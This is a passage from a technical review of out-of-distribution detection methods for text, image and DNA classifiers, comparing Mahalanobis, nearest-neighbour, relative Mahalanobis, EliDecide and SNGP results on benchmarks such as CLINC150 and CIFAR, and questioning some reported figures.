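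RoBERTa had the highest average AUROC but wrongly flagged more reviews than BERT Base at the strict threshold. It did worst with captions and translation sentences as the OOD inputs, wrongly flagging 61% and 65% of the reviews, respectively. All five OOD collections came from a different domain than the film reviews, so the experiment did not measure how well transformers detect a new class within a familiar domain.

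### RoBERTa without fine-tuning

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested both situations. They computed familiarity scores from the embeddings of an untouched RoBERTa, meaning one whose weights had not changed since pre-training, and compared them with scores from fine-tuned copies. One score was the Mahalanobis score. The other was the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example:

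$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $z$ is the embedding of $x$ scaled to length 1, and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training embedding, scaled the same way. The best choice was $k=1$, the nearest neighbour. This score needs no class labels and makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Both scores need a collection of in-distribution texts for comparison, even when the encoder is not fine-tuned.

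Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned the other copies for ten epochs (passes through the training data) in three ways. The first used cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. The second continued masked language modelling on the task's texts for three epochs before the same classifier training. The third added a contrastive loss, which pulls together the embeddings of texts with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. The table gives AUROCs for the model without fine-tuning and the model fine-tuned with cross-entropy.

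| In-distribution and OOD texts | Untouched: nearest neighbour | Untouched: Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned: nearest neighbour | Fine-tuned: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, CLINC150 queries | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.3% | 96.4% |
| Newsgroup posts, RTE sentence pairs | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| Newsgroup posts, long film reviews (IMDB) | 98.8% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Long film reviews, short ones (SST-2) | 96.7% | 99.6% | 86.5% | 89.3% |
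| Known news categories, new ones | 81.6% | 55.0% | 92.4% | 88.7% |

In the last row, the known and new texts are headlines from the same news site, HuffPost. The researchers put similar categories, such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", on the same side of the split. The paper's main table gives a Mahalanobis AUROC of 87.7% for both cross-entropy and the contrastive loss. This is probably a copying error, because the two rows are identical in every column and the detailed results give 88.7% for cross-entropy and 87.7% for the contrastive loss.

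With a threshold that accepts 95% of the known headlines, the model's Mahalanobis score also accepted 94% of the new ones before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it still accepted 48%.

Uppaal and colleagues obtained the perfect score on CLINC150 when they used its out-of-scope test queries as the OOD set for a classifier of newsgroup topics. The detector only had to distinguish short requests to an assistant from newsgroup posts, so supported requests, such as asking for a bank balance, would have counted as OOD too. Detecting out-of-scope queries within CLINC150 requires separating them from supported requests of the same length and style. Fine-tuned classifiers had reached an AUROC of about 97% on that task with MSP, but Uppaal and colleagues did not test the model without fine-tuning on it.

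A detector can also score highly by rejecting texts that the classifier would label correctly. IMDB and SST-2 both contain positive and negative film reviews, so by the class-based definition neither is OOD for a classifier trained on the other. Yet the Mahalanobis score from the model without fine-tuning separated them with an AUROC of 99.6%. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB labelled 91% of SST-2 reviews correctly, so a detector that rejected nearly all of them would mostly discard correct predictions.

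### Domain clusters and class clusters

Uppaal and colleagues explain these results by how the embeddings cluster. Before fine-tuning, the mean embeddings of the newsgroup topics were on average only 1.5 degrees apart, and a typical post lay 4.3 degrees from the mean of its topic. The posts therefore formed one compact cluster, and text from most other domains lay well outside it. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the topic means were about 91 degrees apart and each topic had its own cluster. Texts from other domains tended to land in the gaps between the topics they most resembled, which made them harder to tell from unusual newsgroup posts.

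Before fine-tuning, the model had the opposite problem with the news headlines, whose known categories overlapped heavily. The means of these categories were 3.1 degrees apart, but a typical headline lay 9.2 degrees from the mean of its own category. The new categories overlapped with the known ones too, and their headlines were on average only about 0.14 degrees further from the nearest known mean than headlines from known categories were. One epoch of fine-tuning increased this difference to about 12 degrees.

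A bank's assistant would have the same problem. Without fine-tuning, its encoder would probably place a question about football far from the bank's training queries, but it might place a request for an unsupported mortgage service among them. To detect the mortgage request, the encoder has to separate different kinds of banking requests, and pre-training alone may not separate them enough.

The nearest-neighbour score performed better despite the overlap, at 81.6% compared with 55.0% for the Mahalanobis score. This is probably because the class means almost coincided, so the distance to the nearest one mostly measured how typical a headline was of news in general. The nearest-neighbour score compares a headline with individual examples, so it can use smaller groupings, such as headlines about one sport.

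The table shows how AUROC changes during fine-tuning with cross-entropy. The other-domain test uses newsgroup posts and RTE sentence pairs, and the new-category test uses the headlines. MSP needs a trained classifier, so the table has no MSP value for the start of fine-tuning.

| Epochs | Other domain: Mahalanobis | Other domain: MSP | New categories: Mahalanobis | New categories: nearest neighbour | New categories: MSP |
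|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | – | 55.0% | 81.6% | – |
| 1 | 96.1% | 75.7% | 82.9% | 92.7% | 73.9% |
| 3 | 95.7% | 80.8% | 86.7% | 93.4% | 74.9% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 83.3% | 88.7% | 92.4% | 84.4% |

Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early to keep more of the ability to detect other domains. With cross-entropy, stopping after one epoch instead of ten raises the Mahalanobis AUROC on the other domain by less than two points, but lowers accuracy on the newsgroup topics from 86% to 79%. It would also make the Mahalanobis score worse at detecting new news categories. The case for early stopping is somewhat stronger with the extra masked language modelling, where the AUROC on the other domain fell from 95.5% after one epoch to 91.9% after ten.

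Fine-tuning also affected detection differently on headlines than on DNA. Before fine-tuning, the DNA transformer had a Mahalanobis AUROC of about 48% on new bacteria. The score rose early in fine-tuning and then fell back to 56%. On headlines, the score began almost as low but was still close to its best after ten epochs. The two experiments differed in network, data and length of training, so it is unclear which difference prevented a similar fall on headlines.

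### Keeping the untouched encoder

Freezing the encoder and training only a final classification layer preserves the pre-trained embeddings. Uppaal and colleagues tried this on the newsgroup posts and reached an accuracy of only 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of training the whole network. The pre-trained embeddings may contain the necessary information, but a single linear layer could not use it well.

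A system can instead run two encoders, one untouched and one fine-tuned. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) tested this with images in *Domain Feature Collapse* and gave a theoretical reason why fine-tuning on a single domain might remove information about that domain. If every training image is an X-ray, a representation that keeps only the information needed to distinguish diseases will lose the fact that an image is an X-ray. Their proof assumes perfect compression, which real networks do not reach.

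In the experiment, a nearest-neighbour filter first rejected images from other domains, using the image network DinoV2 without fine-tuning. The remaining images went to a detector that used a fine-tuned copy of DinoV2. The researchers withheld a random third of the classes from each of ten datasets, which included satellite photographs and tissue samples, and averaged the results.

| Detector | AUROC, other domains | AUROC, withheld classes |
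|---|---|---|
| Untouched network, nearest neighbour | 99.6% | 65.1% |
| Fine-tuned network, Mahalanobis | 93.4% | 75.9% |
| Filter, then fine-tuned network with Mahalanobis | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The pattern resembles the one in text, although the fine-tuned network clearly kept much of the information about its domain. The filter almost eliminated the gap on other domains but made no real difference to detecting withheld classes. At a bank, such a filter could catch the football question and leave the mortgage request as hard to detect as before. It would also reject about 1% of ordinary requests, because Yang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 99% of the training data.

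The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a score that divides the likelihood of a text under a fine-tuned language model by its likelihood under the same model before fine-tuning. The original model serves the same purpose as the background model in the DNA likelihood ratio, but it was trained on a vast range of real text instead of mutated copies of the in-distribution data.

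### Training an encoder to leave room for unknown intents

Researchers have also changed the training itself so that unknown intents will be easier to detect. Some methods use a contrastive loss to make each intent's cluster more compact. For a batch of queries with embeddings $z_i$ of length 1, the loss is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P_i|} \sum_{p \in P_i} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A_i} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

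where $P_i$ contains the other queries in the batch with the same intent as query $i$, and $A_i$ contains all the other queries. The product $z_i \cdot z_a$ measures similarity, and a small temperature $\tau$ magnifies differences. Suppose a "balance" query has a similarity of 0.8 to another balance query and 0.6 to a "transfer" query. With $\tau = 0.07$, its loss is about 0.06. If the two similarities were the other way round, the loss would be about 2.9, and training would strongly push the embeddings to change.

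The contrastive loss seems to have only a small benefit for detection. After ten epochs in Uppaal and colleagues' test on news categories, its AUROC was within one point of cross-entropy's with either distance score. With MSP, cross-entropy scored about two points higher.

Other methods, such as DETER, train the classifier on artificial out-of-scope examples. They usually blend the embeddings $h_a$ and $h_b$ of two queries with different intents as $h = \theta h_a + (1-\theta) h_b$, where $\theta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The classifier learns to assign these blends to an extra "unknown" class.

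*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) extends DETER and reports F1 scores on unknown queries of 98.6%, 96.5% and 92.5% with 25%, 50% and 75% of CLINC150's intents known. The number of artificial examples made little difference on this dataset, even when there were very few. These scores raise some of the same doubts as DETER's. The paper's data summary again lists queries from unselected intents among the unknown training examples. The paper also describes the rejection threshold as tuned only on known intents, but according to its account of the experiments, the validation set used to choose the threshold included 221 unrelated questions.

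The choice of encoder mattered more. Rashwan and colleagues combined a general sentence encoder with a second one, and tested different versions of the second on BANKING77. With a quarter of the intents known and all their labels available, replacing a general RoBERTa-based version with one that had also trained on unlabelled CLINC150 queries raised the F1 score from 66% to 91% on known intents and from 90% to 96% on unknown queries. Further training can evidently help a great deal when it uses text similar to the requests the system will receive, even without labels. However, about a third of the unknown queries in this test were CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries. Most of those have nothing to do with banking, so the test was easier than one made up only of banking requests.

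### Drawing an ellipsoid around each intent

A third group of methods learns a boundary around each known intent and rejects queries that fall outside. Earlier versions used a ball around the mean embedding. EliDecide, introduced by Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, uses ellipsoids instead, because the queries for one intent may vary much more in some directions than in others.

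1. It fine-tunes BERT on the known intents with the contrastive loss. Each query becomes a vector of 768 numbers, scaled to length 1.

2. For each intent $k$, it computes the mean embedding $c_k$ and the average distance $\Delta_k$ of the training queries from that mean.

3. It learns a matrix $A_k$ for each intent. A query with embedding $z$ is inside the boundary if

$$r_k(z) = \lVert A_k(z - c_k) \rVert \le \Delta_k$$

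4. During training, a known query outside its own boundary adds a loss of $r_k(z) - \Delta_k$, which makes the ellipsoid expand. Artificial unknown queries make it contract. Each is a random mixture of three queries with different intents, weighted so that one of them usually dominates. An artificial query $z'$ adds the loss

$$L_k(z') = \begin{cases} \Delta_k - r_k(z') + \beta & \text{if } r_k(z') < \Delta_k \\ \beta\, e^{\Delta_k - r_k(z')} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

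5. For a new query, it finds the intent with the nearest mean and checks whether the query is inside that intent's ellipsoid. If not, it rejects the query.

A two-dimensional example shows how the matrix shapes the boundary. Let $\Delta_k = 1$, and let $A_k$ multiply the first coordinate by 0.5 and the second by 2. The ellipsoid then extends 2 units from its centre in the first direction and 0.5 units in the second. A query 1.5 units from the centre in the first direction has $r_k = 0.75$ and is inside, but one at the same distance in the second direction has $r_k = 3$ and is outside. A ball with the same centre would put both queries on the same side of the boundary. The Mahalanobis score also scales distance by direction, but it uses one covariance matrix for all classes, whereas EliDecide learns a separate matrix for each intent.

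The contraction loss acts on both sides of the boundary. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value the researchers used, an artificial query inside the boundary at $r_k = 0.4$ adds a loss of 1.1, while one well outside it at $r_k = 3$ adds 0.07.

Zou and colleagues used the protocol that treats a random 25%, 50% or 75% of CLINC150's intents as known. They removed the other intents from the training and validation data and averaged the results of five runs. According to the extended version of *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025), the test set had 5,700 queries, the same number as in DETER's tests. The researchers ran all the methods on one software platform with BERT. KNNCL, in the table, combines contrastive learning with a detector that flags queries in sparsely populated regions. The table's first row is a calculation for comparison.

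| | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: reject everything | 80% | 61% | 41% |
| Accuracy: MSP | 53.1% | 74.3% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy: KNNCL | 93.0% | 89.1% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy: EliDecide | 92.6% | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| Average F1: KNNCL | 82.1% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Average F1: EliDecide | 84.5% | 88.6% | 90.2% |

With 25% of the intents known, four-fifths of the test queries are unknown, so accuracy mostly reflects detection. The F1 score is an average over 38 known intents and one unknown class, so detection directly accounts for only one thirty-ninth of it. Here EliDecide is slightly behind KNNCL in accuracy but ahead in F1, which suggests that it was better than KNNCL at handling known intents rather than at detecting unknown ones. Its F1 score had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points across runs.

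In further tests, the best balls, with the size chosen separately for each column, scored about 1 to 2 points lower in F1 than the ellipsoids. Replacing the contrastive loss with ordinary classifier training lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Replacing the contraction loss with the one from an earlier ball method lowered F1 from 84.5% to 37.4% when 25% of the intents were known. Each matrix has 768 × 768 entries, almost 590,000, but CLINC150 has only 100 training queries per intent. Such a flexible boundary may need the artificial queries to stop it from expanding too far.

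EliDecide did less well on BANKING77, where the unknown requests are also about banking. With 75% of the intents known, its accuracy was 82.0%, seven points lower than on CLINC150. Zou and colleagues also used BANKING77 to test the method with embeddings from Llama 3, a much larger model than BERT. With 25% of the intents known, accuracy was 54.2% using Llama 3 without fine-tuning and 83.7% after fine-tuning, compared with 85.8% for BERT. Rejecting every request would have scored about 75%. The larger model therefore still needed fine-tuning when all the requests came from one domain.

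### A frozen encoder for sentences

Fine-tuning on the known intents is not always necessary, even within a domain. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) used a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, without changing its weights in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*. Unlike the untouched RoBERTa, this encoder had already been trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together.

Their system divides each intent's training queries into two clusters and draws a boundary around each. The boundary's radius is $\mu + \lambda\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's centre. The system rejects queries outside every boundary and sends the rest to a separate intent classifier.

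| CLINC150 | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on unknown queries: Xu and colleagues | 95.0% | 92.0% | 87.1% |
| F1 on unknown queries: DA-ADB | 93.2% | 90.1% | 86.0% |
| F1 on known intents: Xu and colleagues | 71.8% | 80.0% | 66.3% |
| F1 on known intents: DA-ADB | 79.6% | 85.6% | 88.4% |

The lead on unknown queries is small and uncertain. Xu and colleagues used their own data split, but most of their figures for other methods, including DA-ADB, are identical to those in the *DROID* paper, which used the standard split. They also used some out-of-scope examples to choose $\lambda$.

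They attribute the weak results on known intents to the second classifier and suggest using a better one, but the boundaries may also be partly responsible. For CLINC150, they set $\lambda$ to 0.5. If the distances followed a bell curve, about 31% of the training queries would lie outside the boundary of their own cluster. Some of these would fall inside another cluster's boundary and still be accepted. The system would reject the rest before they reached the intent classifier, so a better classifier could not recover them.

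## Two detection methods tested on images, DNA and user queries

Most papers on OOD detection test a method on only one kind of data. Researchers at Google tested two of their methods, the relative Mahalanobis score and a classifier design called SNGP, on photographs, bacterial DNA and the user queries in CLINC150. Both methods detected unfamiliar queries and photographs much better than unfamiliar bacteria. Neither beat a briefly fine-tuned BERT with MSP by even one point of AUROC on CLINC150, and neither matched the 2019 likelihood ratio on DNA.

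### Subtracting what all the classes share

The Mahalanobis score uses the distance from an input's embedding to the nearest class mean. Ren, Fort and colleagues subtract a second distance from it. They fit a single Gaussian to all the training embeddings, ignoring the labels:

$$\mu_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x_i)-\mu_0\bigr)\bigl(f(x_i)-\mu_0\bigr)^{\top}$$

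Write $\text{MD}_c(x)$ for the Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, and $\text{MD}_0(x)$ for the distance to this background Gaussian. The relative Mahalanobis score is

$$s_{\text{RMaha}}(x) = -\min_{c}\,\bigl[\text{MD}_c(x) - \text{MD}_0(x)\bigr]$$

The score works with any trained classifier. It needs no examples of OOD inputs and has no settings to tune.

It is also a likelihood ratio. The log-density of a Gaussian is minus half the Mahalanobis distance, plus a term that depends only on the covariance matrix. If $p_c$ is the Gaussian for class $c$ and $p_0$ is the background Gaussian, then

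$$\log p_c(x) - \log p_0(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\text{MD}_c(x) - \text{MD}_0(x)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

The last term is the same for every input, so the relative score ranks inputs in the same order as the largest of these ratios. Ren, Fort and colleagues took the idea from the likelihood ratio for DNA reads, but they fit the background model to the same embeddings as the class models instead of training it on mutated reads.

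The two models need not be Gaussian. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Ren, Fort and colleagues also fitted a normalising flow, a more flexible density model, to the embeddings. Subtracting a background flow raised the AUROC from 76.1% to 78.3%. The simpler Gaussians did better, at 81.0%.

### How uninformative dimensions swamp the distance

To find out why the ordinary distance fails on near-OOD inputs, Ren, Fort and colleagues split it into independent parts. The eigenvectors $v_d$ of the covariance matrix are perpendicular directions in which the embeddings vary independently, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_d$ is the variance in that direction. The distance from a mean $\mu$ is then a sum over all $D$ directions:

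$$\text{MD}(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}, \qquad l_d = v_d^{\top}\bigl(f(x)-\mu\bigr)$$

Dividing by the variance puts all directions on the same scale, so a direction that carries no information about the class counts as much as one that does.

In a network they trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images lay clearly further from the class means than CIFAR-100 images did along the 120 directions with the largest eigenvalues. Along the remaining directions, the two sets were about equally far from the means. Those directions contributed a large part of the total distance, and their random variation hid much of the difference between the sets.

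The effect is easy to calculate in a simulation by the same team. Each input has 1,024 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first entry is centred on −1 for one known class, 1 for the other, and −3 or 3 for OOD inputs. The other 1,023 entries are centred on 0 for all inputs. The table gives the expected contributions to the distance.

| | Known input | OOD input |
|---|---|---|
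| First entry, distance to nearest class | 1 | 65 |
| Other 1,023 entries, distance to nearest class | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| First entry, distance to background | 1 | 8.5 |
| Other 1,023 entries, distance to background | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Relative distance | 0 | about 56 |

The first entry separates the two groups perfectly. But the sum of the other entries has a standard deviation of about 45 across inputs, which is large compared with the difference of 64 in the first. The ordinary distance therefore ranks only about 83% of pairs correctly, matching the AUROC in the simulation. In the relative distance, each input's other entries appear twice with opposite signs and almost cancel, so the AUROC rises to 100%.

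On the real images, the relative score raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. The ordinary distance reached 79.7% when it used only the top 76 directions and discarded the uninformative ones, but a developer would need OOD examples to find how many directions to keep.

The subtraction can make some unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. If an input differs from the training data only in a direction that all the classes share, both distances grow equally and the relative score doesn't change. Inputs from another domain may differ in such directions. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, the 2022 paper by Liu, Padhy and colleagues that describes SNGP, reports results consistent with this. With an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the relative score lowered the AUROC from 95.9% to 92.4% on house numbers and from 99.4% to 90.6% on photographs of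 textures.

### The relative score on three kinds of data

Ren, Fort and colleagues tested the scores on networks trained from scratch, pre-trained networks without fine-tuning, and fine-tuned networks. MSP requires a trained classifier, so it cannot be computed for networks that were only pre-trained.

| Training and test | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No pre-training** | | | |
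| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| DNA | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
| **Pre-training alone** | | | |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 (Vision Transformer) | 67.19% | 79.91% | – |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 (CLIP) | 71.40% | 81.83% | – |
| DNA (transformer) | 48.46% | 60.36% | – |
| CLINC150 (BERT) | 75.48% | 91.98% | – |
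| **Pre-training and fine-tuning** | | | |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 (Vision Transformer) | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
| DNA (transformer) | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |
| CLINC150 (BERT) | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |

Without fine-tuning, the relative score beat the ordinary one in every test. The gain was largest on CLINC150, at more than 16 points. BERT has not learned to separate the intents before fine-tuning, so most of the variation in its embeddings probably has little to do with them. RoBERTa without fine-tuning had the same weakness on news headlines.

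The 91.98% from pre-training alone on CLINC150 is about the same as the 91.5% that Podolskiy and colleagues reported for a trained classifier that uses only which words occur. Fine-tuning BERT on the intents then removed roughly 70% of the remaining ranking errors.

After fine-tuning, the ordinary score was slightly better than the relative score on images and queries. Ren, Fort and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative features, so the subtraction has little left to correct. On DNA, however, the relative score was 16 points better. The DNA figures come from the end of training, when the ordinary score is weakest. The relative score held steady as training continued, so a laboratory could use it without needing examples of unknown bacteria to choose a checkpoint. But on DNA it was no better than MSP, and both were more than three points below the generative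 likelihood ratio's 75.5%.

The paper's results for BiT, a convolutional image network, probably include a copying error. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score gets 81.37% and the relative score gets 84.60%, both before and after fine-tuning. Fort and colleagues reported 81.7% for a fine-tuned BiT with the ordinary Mahalanobis score, so the values before fine-tuning are more likely to be wrong.

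### SNGP and distance from the training data

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) changes the classifier itself so that it gives less confident probabilities for inputs farther from the training data.

Liu and colleagues first ask what a classifier should predict when its training gives it no information about an input. They treat this as a game in which an opponent chooses the true label to make the prediction as bad as possible. If the classifier favours some classes, the opponent picks one of the others, so the safest prediction gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. When an input may or may not come from the training domain, the best prediction is a mixture:

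$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{in})\,p(\text{in} \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\,p(\text{out} \mid x)$$

A classifier therefore needs to estimate how likely an input is to lie outside the training domain. Liu and colleagues propose basing this estimate on the input's distance from the training data. They note that the argument is deliberately pessimistic. If a classifier trained with a "truck" class is given an image of a pickup truck, a prediction that favours "truck" is sensible, so the argument applies least well to near-OOD inputs.

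An ordinary final layer's confidence depends on how far the embedding lies from the boundaries between classes, so it can be high even for inputs far from all the training data.

**Limiting how much a layer can stretch distances.** Distances between embeddings are useful only if they reflect real differences between inputs. A network may map different inputs to nearly the same embedding, as in the earlier example of dogs among cats. Many networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input: $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If the correction never stretches a distance by more than a factor $\alpha < 1$, it cannot cancel the original difference between two inputs. After $B$ blocks,

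$$(1-\alpha)^{B}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^{B}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit. The largest singular value of a weight matrix $W$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. At each training step, the method estimates this value as $\hat\lambda$ and, if $\hat\lambda$ exceeds a chosen limit $c$, replaces $W$ with $cW/\hat\lambda$.

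The guarantee is loose even when it holds. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, a distance could shrink to a thousandth of its size or grow 58-fold. The classifiers tested also did not fully meet its conditions. Liu and colleagues set $c$ to 6 for the image network and 10 for the DNA network, because tighter limits can reduce accuracy. The DNA network has no residual blocks, so limiting how much it stretches distances does not stop it from merging different reads. In BERT, they normalised only one layer, close to the output, because they found that pre-training already preserved distances well. Spectral normalisation is best understood here as a mild constraint, and the experiments have to show whether it helps.

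**Replacing the final layer.** A Gaussian process predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. SNGP uses the similarity

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert^2\right)$$

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls quickly towards 0 with distance. Let $K$ now be the matrix of similarities between training examples, $k_x$ the similarities between a new input and each of them, $y$ the training values and $\tau$ a small noise term. In the simplest case, where the process predicts a number, the mean and variance of the prediction are

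$$m(x) = k_x^{\top}(K+\tau I)^{-1}y, \qquad v(x) = 1 - k_x^{\top}(K+\tau I)^{-1}k_x$$

With one training example, a training value of 3 and $\tau = 0.1$, they change with distance as follows.

| Distance from the training example | Similarity | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.73 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Far from the data, the mean returns to 0 and the variance reaches its maximum. In a classifier, the means are the logits, and equal logits of 0 give every class the same probability. SNGP also uses the variance to reduce confidence directly:

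$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right)$$

The sports question from the first section had logits of 2, 0 and −1, which gave "balance" a probability of 84%. If the variance were 10, the formula would divide the logits by about 2.2, and "balance" would get 60%. If the question also lay far from every training query, the logits themselves would shrink, and the probability would approach 33%.

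An exact Gaussian process requires inverting a matrix with a row for every training example, which is impractical for a million DNA reads. Liu and colleagues approximate it with about a thousand cosine functions of the embedding. The weights inside the cosines are random and fixed, and the network learns only how to combine the results. The variance comes from a matrix computed during the last pass through the training data. A new input then needs one run through the network, compared with ten for an ensemble of ten classifiers.

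### SNGP on three kinds of data

Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with an ordinary network, with versions of SNGP that had only one of its two parts, and with deep ensembles (five networks for DNA, ten for images). They used MSP as the score throughout and also reported the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute ECE, they sorted predictions into 15 groups by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence differs from accuracy by five percentage points on average.

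| | CLINC150: AUROC | CLINC150: ECE | DNA: AUROC | DNA: ECE | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.7% | 0.024 | 64.0% | 0.049 | 79.5% | 0.107 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 92.2% | 0.037 | 65.8% | 0.025 | 79.3% | 0.111 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 94.1% | 0.075 | 65.4% | 0.041 | 79.7% | 0.034 |
| SNGP | 96.9% | 0.014 | 67.2% | 0.019 | 79.8% | 0.030 |
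| Deep ensemble | 96.4% | 0.013 | 67.1% | 0.014 | 81.4% | 0.041 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 97.3% | 0.009 | 68.7% | 0.049 | 81.9% | 0.028 |

SNGP apparently gained seven points on CLINC150, three on DNA and almost none on CIFAR-10 images. On a far-OOD test with SVHN house numbers, however, the image network's AUROC rose from 79.9% to 84.6%, and the Gaussian process layer alone gave most of that gain. This fits the theory, which applies best to inputs far from the training data.

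On DNA, one SNGP network did about as well as an ensemble of five ordinary networks, but its improvement is small compared with the differences between papers. Ren, Fort and colleagues reported 66.5% for the same kind of convolutional network with MSP and 69.0% with the relative Mahalanobis score. A laboratory could therefore gain more by changing the score on an ordinary network than by retraining it as an SNGP.

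Calibration and detection often changed independently. On CLINC150, the Gaussian process layer alone raised the AUROC by more than four points but tripled the ECE. On DNA, the ensemble of SNGPs had the best AUROC and accuracy, yet its ECE was as high as the ordinary network's. The DNA calibration test included only reads from known genera, so a low ECE there does not show that confidence is accurate on reads from new genera.

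According to the paper, calibration on CLINC150 was measured on in-scope and out-of-scope queries together, but that is hard to reconcile with calibration errors as low as 0.024. A classifier with no "unknown" option gets every out-of-scope query wrong, so its accuracy on the full test set could not exceed 82%. For the calibration error to be so small, its average confidence would have to be about as low as its accuracy. The reported errors probably describe only the in-scope queries.

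SNGP provides another test of the relative Mahalanobis score. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, replacing a standard network with SNGP lowered the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis score from 78.0% to 57.6%, but that of the relative score only from 80.9% to 80.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that SNGP keeps more background features in its embeddings, which is consistent with its aim of preserving distances. Those features would dominate the ordinary distance and mostly cancel in the relative one.

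### Two results for the same BERT

The seven-point gain on CLINC150 depends on a surprisingly weak baseline. Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 89.7% for an ordinary BERT with MSP, while Ren, Fort and colleagues report 96.99%. Four people worked on both papers, both teams used the same public code collection, and both classifiers were 96.5% accurate on in-scope queries.

The lower figure is the unusual one. BERT should not detect out-of-scope queries less well than Podolskiy and colleagues' word-count classifier, which reached 91.5%.

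The length of training is the most likely explanation. Ren, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three epochs. Liu and colleagues list 40 epochs for SNGP and 150 for "the original BERT model", apparently their ordinary network. After that many passes through 15,000 queries, a classifier may assign a probability close to 1 to a single label for almost every query, including queries that fit none of its labels. The log loss also supports this explanation. It averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it heavily penalises confident mistakes. It was 3.56 for the ordinary BERT and 1.22 for SNGP, although their accuracy was almost the same.

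Other tests only partly support this explanation. Longer fine-tuning barely lowered the AUROC of MSP on DNA and raised it on news headlines, but both experiments ran for far fewer than 150 epochs.

A different familiarity score could also have contributed. The CLINC150 figures date from 2020, when the team's image tests used the Dempster–Shafer score, which depends on the overall size of the logits:

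$$s_{\text{DS}}(x) = 1 - \frac{K}{K + \sum_{c} e^{z_c}}$$

The 2022 paper describes all its main results as based on MSP. If the CLINC150 results used the older score, that could favour SNGP, whose logits are designed to shrink as inputs get farther from the training data. But with an ordinary network on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the two scores gave 80.4% and 79.5%, so the choice of score would not usually make a seven-point difference.

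The test data are a less likely cause. Liu and colleagues describe CLINC150 as having 1,500 out-of-scope queries, while the published dataset has 1,200. This may be a loose description. Chance is a very unlikely cause, because their figure averages ten runs with a standard deviation of about one point.

Training an ordinary BERT for 3, 40 and 150 epochs and computing both scores each time would settle the question. For now, SNGP's 96.9% on CLINC150 is best read as equal to what an unmodified BERT achieves after brief fine-tuning. SNGP may still be useful to developers who train for a long time, if it prevents the decline that seems to have occurred in the ordinary network.

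### Image detectors in 2025 and 2026

Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++, a later distance score for images, scales every embedding to length 1 before computing the class means and the covariance matrix. The Mahalanobis score assumes that the classes form Gaussian clouds of the same shape, and embeddings of equal length fit this assumption better.

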